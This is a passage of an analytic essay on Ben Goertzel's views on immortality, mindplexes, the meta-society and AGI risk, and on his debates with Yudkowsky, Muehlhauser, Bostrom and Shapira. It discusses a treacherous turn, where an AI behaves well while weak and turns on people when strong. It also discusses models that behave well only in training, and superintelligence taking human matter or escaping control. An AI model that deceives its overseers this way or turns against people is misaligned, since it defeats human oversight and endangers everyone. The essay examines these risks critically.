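In the dedication of the Manifesto, Goertzel counts the death of great minds like Turchin's among the "absurd horrors" that he hopes science will abolish. He writes that helping with life extension research is one of the most important things anybody can do. He objects to involuntary death, and says that imposing immortality on people who don't want it would be nearly as bad as imposing death on people who don't want to die.

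On his blog in August 2010, Goertzel responded to the view that death gives life its meaning. He accepted that death adds meaning, but said that being tortured or dying of cancer also has a special meaningfulness, and people try to avoid those. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks meaning is enough to justify death. He also thought an infinite life would have a different and probably much better kind of depth. That is only a hope, and the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearably boring unless the person changed so much that it was hardly their life anymore.

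Goertzel also worries about change, and in the Manifesto he asks what would be left of him if he lived a billion years and changed by 1% each year. If 1% of the remaining original patterns disappeared every year, about 37% would be left after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. He thinks this loss is fine as long as the self feels it is continuing at each stage. Keeping that feeling probably limits how fast a mind can improve, so he imagines some minds giving up continuity to improve faster.

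Goertzel is less sure what immortality would do to a society, because old minds get stuck in their habits and new ones bring new perspectives. He doesn't know the ideal mix of death and long life, but he is confident that there is far too much death now.

Goertzel has also worked on aging professionally. In 2011 he was chief technology officer of Genescient, a biopharma company, where he used machine learning to analyze genetic data. Genescient's founding chief scientist was Michael Rose, a biologist known for breeding long-lived fruit flies. Goertzel told Dambrot that he hoped to use OpenCog in the Genescient work within a couple of years. Rejuve, a later venture from the SingularityNET group, collects people's health data for longevity research. When Goertzel spoke to Shapira in 2026, he still listed curing aging among the tasks for AGI.

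### Linked brains and the mindplex

Goertzel expects that people who keep their biological brains will plug computers into them. In the Manifesto he imagines seeing in the dark, flying a plane as if it were your own body, and having instant mental access to Wikipedia. You could program your interface to keep you focused on studying for eight hours, or to make you fall in love with more suitable people. Links between brains would carry thoughts and emotions directly.

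Experiments on linked brains have been much more modest. The New York Times (2015) reported that Miguel Nicolelis and his colleagues at Duke University had connected the brains of rats and monkeys with electrodes. The animals coordinated their brains to move a simulated arm or recognize simple patterns, and in many trials they did better together than individually. This shows that brains can pool simple signals, which is far short of sharing a thought.

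Goertzel thinks that, with enough connections between them, humans and AIs might merge into a "global brain". In 2009, after *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Kurzweil, he and Kurzweil discussed whether individuality would survive in a machine-augmented brain. In the Manifesto, Goertzel answers that it depends on how people connect to the global brain. Those who plug in directly might give up much of their individuality for a feeling of oneness with a greater mind. Others could use it more as people use the internet, except that their cars, phones and household appliances would all be part of the same nonhuman intelligence. They would make their own choices, but the global brain would influence everything they did.

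If the whole became conscious while its members remained individuals, it would be a mindplex, a group of minds more unified than a society but less so than a single mind. Goertzel told Shapira that Yudkowsky invented the word for him, probably on the SL4 list. Goertzel expects superintelligences to form mindplexes because they could exchange "brain matter" directly, while humans have to reduce their thoughts to speech or email.

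Goertzel also says there is a "pretty strong mathematical and computational argument" that cooperation beats conflict. He claims that agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who compete and hide things from each other. He doesn't spell out the argument, but a simple version is that an agent can always ignore what it learns from others, so free sharing shouldn't make a group less capable.

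In practice, people who share everything sometimes all make the same mistake, which separate teams might have avoided. A larger gap in the argument is that the efficiency of cooperation doesn't show that superintelligences would cooperate, or that they would cooperate on anything good. A group may do best when everyone cooperates, while one member does better still by cheating. When Shapira pressed him about selfish AIs, Goertzel agreed that a mindplex could be malevolent, in which case people outside it would have good reason to want it less well coordinated.

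### The right to stay human

Goertzel's condition is that nobody should have to take part in any of this. In the October 2010 post, he said he would like to see "the good old fashioned human race continue" if some people still want to belong to it.

In the Manifesto, Goertzel predicts that the vast majority of people will transform themselves, quickly or slowly, and that nearly everyone will connect to the global brain because it will be so convenient. Connecting may be voluntary in roughly the way that owning a phone is, since nobody makes you buy one but it gets harder to use a bank without one.

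Goertzel also offers fairly weak assurances to those who do refuse. He writes that any permanent guarantee of human well-being after the Singularity will be "bloody hard to come by". He thinks it is more feasible to come close to guaranteeing a peaceful "controlled ascent" for people who want to increase their powers gradually.

### The meta-society

In December 2010, Goertzel described a patchwork of city-states where humans, uploads and mindplexes could live in the very different ways they would want. He had invented this "meta-society" at 19, as a graduate student in mathematics. Each group would get a plot of land and run it as it liked. New groups would join a queue for land, and city-states that lost too many people could lose their land. A small central government would collect low taxes, protect the environment and enforce a few ground rules, such as no invading your neighbors and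 no imprisoning people in your city-state.

Goertzel based his case for the meta-society on a result in AI theory. Marcus Hutter had proved that an algorithm called AIXI, which searches all possible programs for the one most likely to achieve its goal, is optimally intelligent if it has unlimited computing power. Goertzel wanted a society that was optimal given massive resources and many people. He argued that if some other social order were better, people would realize this and set up their city-states to imitate it. If American-style capitalist democracy were better, for instance, several city-states could practice it together. So no other order could be much better than the meta-society for long.

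This is clever, and it works for arrangements that willing people can set up among themselves, but it fails for any social order that is better because it also binds people who don't consent. For example, perhaps the best society is one where every child learns about the outside world. The meta-society couldn't reproduce that, because the communities that most needed the rule would reject it.

Goertzel saw that city-states could indoctrinate their citizens, but he had no solution. "One person's education is another person's brainwashing," he wrote. He considered requiring every city-state to allow free access to media, but decided that this would intrude too much on their freedom. Citizens could leave, but he noticed that a city-state might tell them nothing about the outside world and revoke the citizenship of anyone who crossed the border. He suggested that the central government run some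 city-states for orphans and outcasts with nowhere else to go.

The argument also requires enough land that nobody fights over it and enough resources that pollution doesn't matter. Goertzel admits that these conditions don't hold now, but expects floating cities, space colonies and molecular manufacturing to bring them closer. He thinks uploading would do even more to relieve the shortage of land. But it could also create a new shortage, because an upload who can copy himself could fill one city-state with his copies and then need another. Somebody would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one person count as a thousand citizens, and the pattern view of the self doesn't settle that.

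Earlier that autumn, Goertzel had suggested creating a single "Transtopia" on Nauru, a Pacific island nation with fewer than 15,000 people and, by his figure, 90% unemployment. If 15,000 adult transhumanists moved there over five years and became citizens, they would be the majority in a democracy. He called the idea "off-the-wall", but also a win-win, since the transhumanists would get freedom and the Nauruans would get a first-world economy. But the Nauruans would also become a minority in their existing small self-governing community, and a deal with their government wouldn't mean that each of them had agreed to it.

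Goertzel says the case for the meta-society assumes that everyone has roughly equal power and intelligence, or that any super-powerful agents are willing to obey the central government. Since he expects superhuman AI, he concedes that the argument makes sense only if the AI chooses to respect the arrangement. He suggests that a benevolent AI might even serve as the central government. It could enforce the ground rules far better than any human police force, but citizens would have no way to remove it, and they would keep their right to leave a city-state, or to remain human, only as long as the AI respected it.

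## Why Goertzel rejects the claim that advanced AI will probably kill everyone

Goertzel was once Director of Research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), Yudkowsky's group, whose views he is known for attacking. He took the title in 2008, when SIAI and Novamente provided seed money for OpenCog. In 2010 he wrote that he had never directed any research at SIAI apart from OpenCog. After a change of leadership, SIAI decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, so he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

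Goertzel retold the story in October 2025 in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, recalling that he was Head of Research in "the early aughts" and left in friendly disagreement. His 2010 account is probably more reliable, since it is more detailed and much closer to the events. The later account adds that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. During the visit, he showed Goertzel a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself.

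### The Scary Idea

When Goertzel blogged about his AGI plans in October 2010, commenters told him that he would kill everybody if he succeeded. One wrote that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". In reply Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this. So he put one together himself, from four premises. The full post, which IEET republished, answers each of them:

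- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel found this plausible, but thought that enough intelligence might bring a sense of connection to other beings.
- Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into something with no respect for them. He doubted this, because human values have always been changing and already take many forms.
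- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people have little hope of stopping it. He thought one was possible but couldn't estimate the odds.
- A hard takeoff from anything but a provably friendly design will very likely produce an AGI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist. He had no strong sense of the probability, and expected it to depend on features of the AGI that experiments would reveal.

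Goertzel agreed that AGI is an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out humanity, but he objected to the claim that it "very probably" would. Someone could reject the Scary Idea and still put the odds of extinction at 20%. His answer to the third premise has also weakened, because he now expects an AGI to become significantly superhuman within a year of reaching human level.

Goertzel's better answer to the first premise is that nobody plans to build a random mind. He recalls giving it to SIAI's Anna Salamon in 2010, when she lectured to a class he and his father taught at Rutgers University. He tells the story in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, an exchange with SIAI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser. By his account, Salamon fell back on saying that the risk was at least not zero, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe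 than sorry.

Goertzel called this retreat from "almost sure" to "not zero" a platitude and thought it intellectually dishonest. His complaint about people who do this is fair. But even a modest chance of extinction would be a good reason for caution, just as you might keep people off a bridge without thinking it will probably collapse.

Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him. Goertzel made a similar concession in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, saying he had a strong intuition that a well-raised OpenCog would turn out benevolent, but could argue only that it might. He added that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. That's true of most projects, but a company has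 to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, even though a drug mostly endangers the people who take it.

### Proof, experiments and bad people

Some of Goertzel's objections don't depend on Cosmism. One is that nobody can prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise. People also don't know how to define "friendly" as a goal precisely enough to prove anything about it. And he suspects that any AGI running on realistic hardware will be somewhat unpredictable. He sketched a design called GOLEM that might provably keep its original goals, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

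This is a good argument against demanding proof of safety, but it's less reassuring about AGI itself, because a machine that nobody can prove safe may be unsafe. Goertzel went further in May 2024, in a post responding to a paper on guaranteed safe AI by the researcher known as Davidad and many co-authors. He titled the post "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

He also argues that people will learn how to make AGI ethical only by building early versions. In 2010 he proposed making artificial toddlers, lab assistants and robot butlers, studying their ethics as well as their abilities, and working out a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go ahead or pause.

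The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a problem with this in his book *Superintelligence*. An AI might cooperate while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong, which he called a "treacherous turn". In a long review of the book, also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) replied that researchers could study when such turns happen by experimenting on AIs below human level. They could learn something that way, but they would see a weak AI behave well whether or not a treacherous turn was coming.

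In 2026 Goertzel told Shapira about early experiments with OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code. It sometimes breaks itself, or misinterprets what its user wants and does the wrong thing. His team now has it test changes on a clone first. It didn't yet have the compassionate goal system he considers essential, which he planned to add by the end of the summer.

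Goertzel said he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right architecture would probably stay compassionate as it rewrote itself. But the argument works only above a certain level of intelligence, roughly where the system can simulate the effects of a change before making it. He couldn't make it work for an AGI that is barely at human level, which is the stage he considers most dangerous.

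His third practical objection is that people are the more immediate threat. In 2010 he worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction than about hard takeoffs. In 2025 he added that automation could destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, leading to terrorism and fascist crackdowns. These dangers are serious, but they don't reduce the danger from an AGI's own goals.

### What would a superintelligence want?

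Goertzel's other objections depend more on his view of minds. He mainly disputes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal. As an example, he and Muehlhauser discussed a superintelligence whose goal is to reshape every molecule into Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" meant here, and why a machine would abandon a goal when doing so would make it less likely to achieve that goal.

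Goertzel replied that an intelligent system that interacted with the universe and could revise its goals would be very unlikely to settle on Mickey Mouse as a goal. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" that intelligence and goals are closely linked in practice. He thought calculating the digits of pi, for instance, was too idiotic a goal to last in a superintelligence. A reader of the Muehlhauser and Goertzel dialogue pointed out that a simple goal can keep a very capable mind busy, since some humans are already obsessed with pi and it leads them to develop new algorithms and build custom supercomputers.

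In 2015 Goertzel compared orthogonality to the thermodynamic possibility that your head will reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves Chairman Mao's writings. The laws of physics allow this, but nobody worries about it. He also attacked Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same means, such as survival and resources. He likened this to a dog assuming that super-dogs will mainly want meat, sex and running around in fields. He argued that an AGI free to build successors unlike itself might well beat one that insisted on preserving its own identity and goals. He may be right, but a contest to build the most powerful successor doesn't sound any safer for humans.

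Goertzel instead favors open-ended intelligence, an idea from David Weinbaum (known as Weaver). Weaver sees a mind as a self-organizing system with drives to preserve itself and to grow beyond what it is. Such a mind adopts goals, revises them and sometimes drops them. If superintelligences are like this, a relentless paperclip maximizer is a poor model of them.

But if an AGI can outgrow the goal of making paperclips, it might also outgrow compassion. In 2015 Goertzel tended to agree that an AGI with human-friendly goals, left free to modify itself, would probably end up with different ones, but he disagreed that this would probably end humanity. By 2026 he thought that a well-built AGI would keep its compassion. These positions are compatible if the AGI's particular goals change while a general concern for others survives, though the idea of open-ended intelligence doesn't imply that this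 concern would survive.

Shapira argued that humans and AIs can have conflicting goals because they live on "the same game board", where one agent's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and all her friends at their playground games, but that isn't what his life is about. The example works because he loves his daughter, but an AI could do a great deal of harm without caring about winning, as builders destroy an ants' nest without having anything against ants.

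In 2025 Goertzel offered some evidence that intelligence brings empathy. Mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans care about a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do. But this is a small sample of related animals, many of which evolved to raise young and live in groups. Readers who discussed Goertzel's 2010 post on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, brought up clever psychopaths. One also pointed to companies, parties and governments that pursue money, publicity or growth figures at the expense of their intended purpose. He asked how people who can't stop these institutions would stop something smarter. Another reader answered that people living under these institutions are better off than people were a century ago.

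One participant argued that an intelligent AGI would cooperate with humans because it would gain from trading with them. Others replied that the usual economic argument compares trading with people only to ignoring them, while a superintelligence could also take the matter people are made of and build something more useful from it.

Goertzel and Shapira disagreed less about the orthogonality thesis than their language suggested. Goertzel called the thesis "dishonest and misleading", but he thought a superintelligence probably could, in principle, have terrible values. He was less sure that such minds make up a large share of possible minds. Both agreed that the important question is which minds people will actually build.

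Goertzel also admitted that he had tried and failed to convince himself that an AGI that starts out nasty would become compassionate. This is a large concession, and it fits with his view that how an AGI starts out matters enormously, which it wouldn't if intelligence reliably produced kindness.

### Raising an AGI

Goertzel's optimism depends on giving AGI a good start, which he thinks is "not that hard". He compares it to bringing up children. You can raise a child like an attack dog or raise one to be warm and loving, and the loving approach often works. He has five children and reports that the three adults are pretty nice people. Shapira objected that it's hard to know how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for it was, and said that an AGI's designers must likewise supply the right architecture and initial goals. This makes the comparison much less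 comforting, because parents don't have to design their child's brain.

In his 2025 essay, Goertzel was somewhat encouraged that developers can use training to influence how language models behave. He saw this as a hint that machines can learn values. But a model could learn to behave well in the situations covered in training without caring about anyone, and then behave quite differently in new ones.

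He also thinks that language models have the wrong architecture, and that his own system, Hyperon, will be better at reflection and moral judgment. If architecture matters that much, success in training language models is weak evidence that Hyperon will be easy to raise.

The essay was a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Goertzel accused them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader pointed out in the comments that the book's main claim is about superintelligence built with anything like current methods. Since Goertzel doesn't think current methods will produce AGI at all, that claim may not apply to the AGI he wants to build.

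### "Killing my grandma"

In 2010, Goertzel told the commenter who had invoked the Holocaust that he leaned toward the opposite charge, that anyone who holds back beneficial AGI over speculative worries is "killing my grandma". He argued that AGI would help cure diseases and greatly extend life, so people die while humanity waits for it.

Goertzel gave no figures, but round numbers can illustrate the tradeoff. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose AGI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then allow 60 million deaths, and the expected number of lives it saved would be 8.2 billion multiplied by the reduction in extinction risk. The two are equal when the risk falls by 60 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. If a year of safety work cut the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save more lives than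 the delay lost, but a cut to only 9.5% would not.

This is generous to Goertzel. If AGI prevented only half of the deaths, the break-even point would fall to just under 0.4 points, and even the second delay would be worthwhile. The calculation also leaves out people not yet born, and counting them would make the case for delay much stronger. Goertzel partly recognized this in 2015, when he wrote that whether AGI came in 2030 or 2300 mattered a lot to him personally, because he wanted to be alive for it, but might not matter much to society as a whole.

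Goertzel replies that a world without AGI is dangerous too. He expects engineered pathogens, advanced nanotechnology and worse weapons, in a world where "warlike people" run major countries. If each year without AGI carried a 0.5% chance of an extinction that AGI would have prevented, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 1.2 percentage points to break even.

The sizes of these risks therefore matter, but Goertzel won't estimate them. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he picked "π percent", because pi is a very nice number. Taken literally, that figure would make removing the whole risk worth a delay of a little over four years. Shapira pointed out that AI may be worth the gamble if civilization has an 80% chance of destroying itself anyway, but that caution makes more sense if the chance is 10%. Goertzel thinks that trying to pinpoint such odds is "a fool's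 game". His refusal is honest, but it means he can't know that waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevents.

### From the AI Nanny to a faster race

Goertzel hasn't always opposed delay. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he wondered whether the best path might be to build an AI to watch over humanity first. According to *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, his plan called for a mildly superhuman AGI, connected to a global surveillance network, that would protect people while they worked out how to have a good Singularity. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

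Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would probably require a way to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself. Goertzel replied that the Nanny could be well above human level without being built for radical self-modification. Muehlhauser suspected that an advanced AI would want to improve itself anyway, because that would help it achieve its goals.

In a 2015 paper Goertzel still defended the Nanny, though he admitted it would be a kind of police state, if a compassionate one. He also attacked Bostrom for contemplating a tightly controlled international AGI project with physically isolated scientists, and quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called Bostrom's scenario "the highway to tyranny". It's hard to see why worldwide surveillance by an AGI would be less tyrannical, unless you already trust the AGI.

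Goertzel's preferred alternative is to develop AGI in the open. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI, but argued that there were options other than holding back development or plunging ahead recklessly. By 2025 Goertzel was calling decentralized development "technically safer". He argued that an AGI is less likely to end up with narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of people help build and govern it. He compared this to open-source software, which is often safer than closed software.

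Open-source software is often safer because outsiders can find and fix mistakes. Openness protects much less against people who want to do harm, since they can copy the code and nobody can take it back. Goertzel recognized this in 2015, when he mentioned ISIS and dictators, but he expected such groups to move much more slowly than the wider technical community.

His case against concentrated power is stronger. He told Shapira that the biggest risks come between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people will be trying to use AGIs for their own ends. He fears that Trump, Xi and Putin will each control one, and that competition will force each AGI to upgrade itself faster than the others. He would rather have many groups in every country working independently, and he doesn't expect a benevolent world government to form in time. He is less worried about the period after superintelligence,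 because he expects the AIs to form a cooperative mindplex.

Shapira then asked what Goertzel would do with a dial that could halve the time to everyone's next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would speed things up, because he thinks he can get there before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway, so "it'll all just happen faster".

But speeding everyone up would shrink Goertzel's lead. Suppose his team would reach AGI in two years and a rival in three. If both worked twice as fast, they would take twelve and eighteen months, which would cut his lead from twelve months to six. By his own account, an AGI needs about six months to become significantly superhuman, and he wants his to upgrade itself cautiously. If he is wrong about being first, he will have helped someone he trusts less to get there sooner. His rivals could give the same reason for speeding up, since most of them presumably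 trust themselves more than they trust him.
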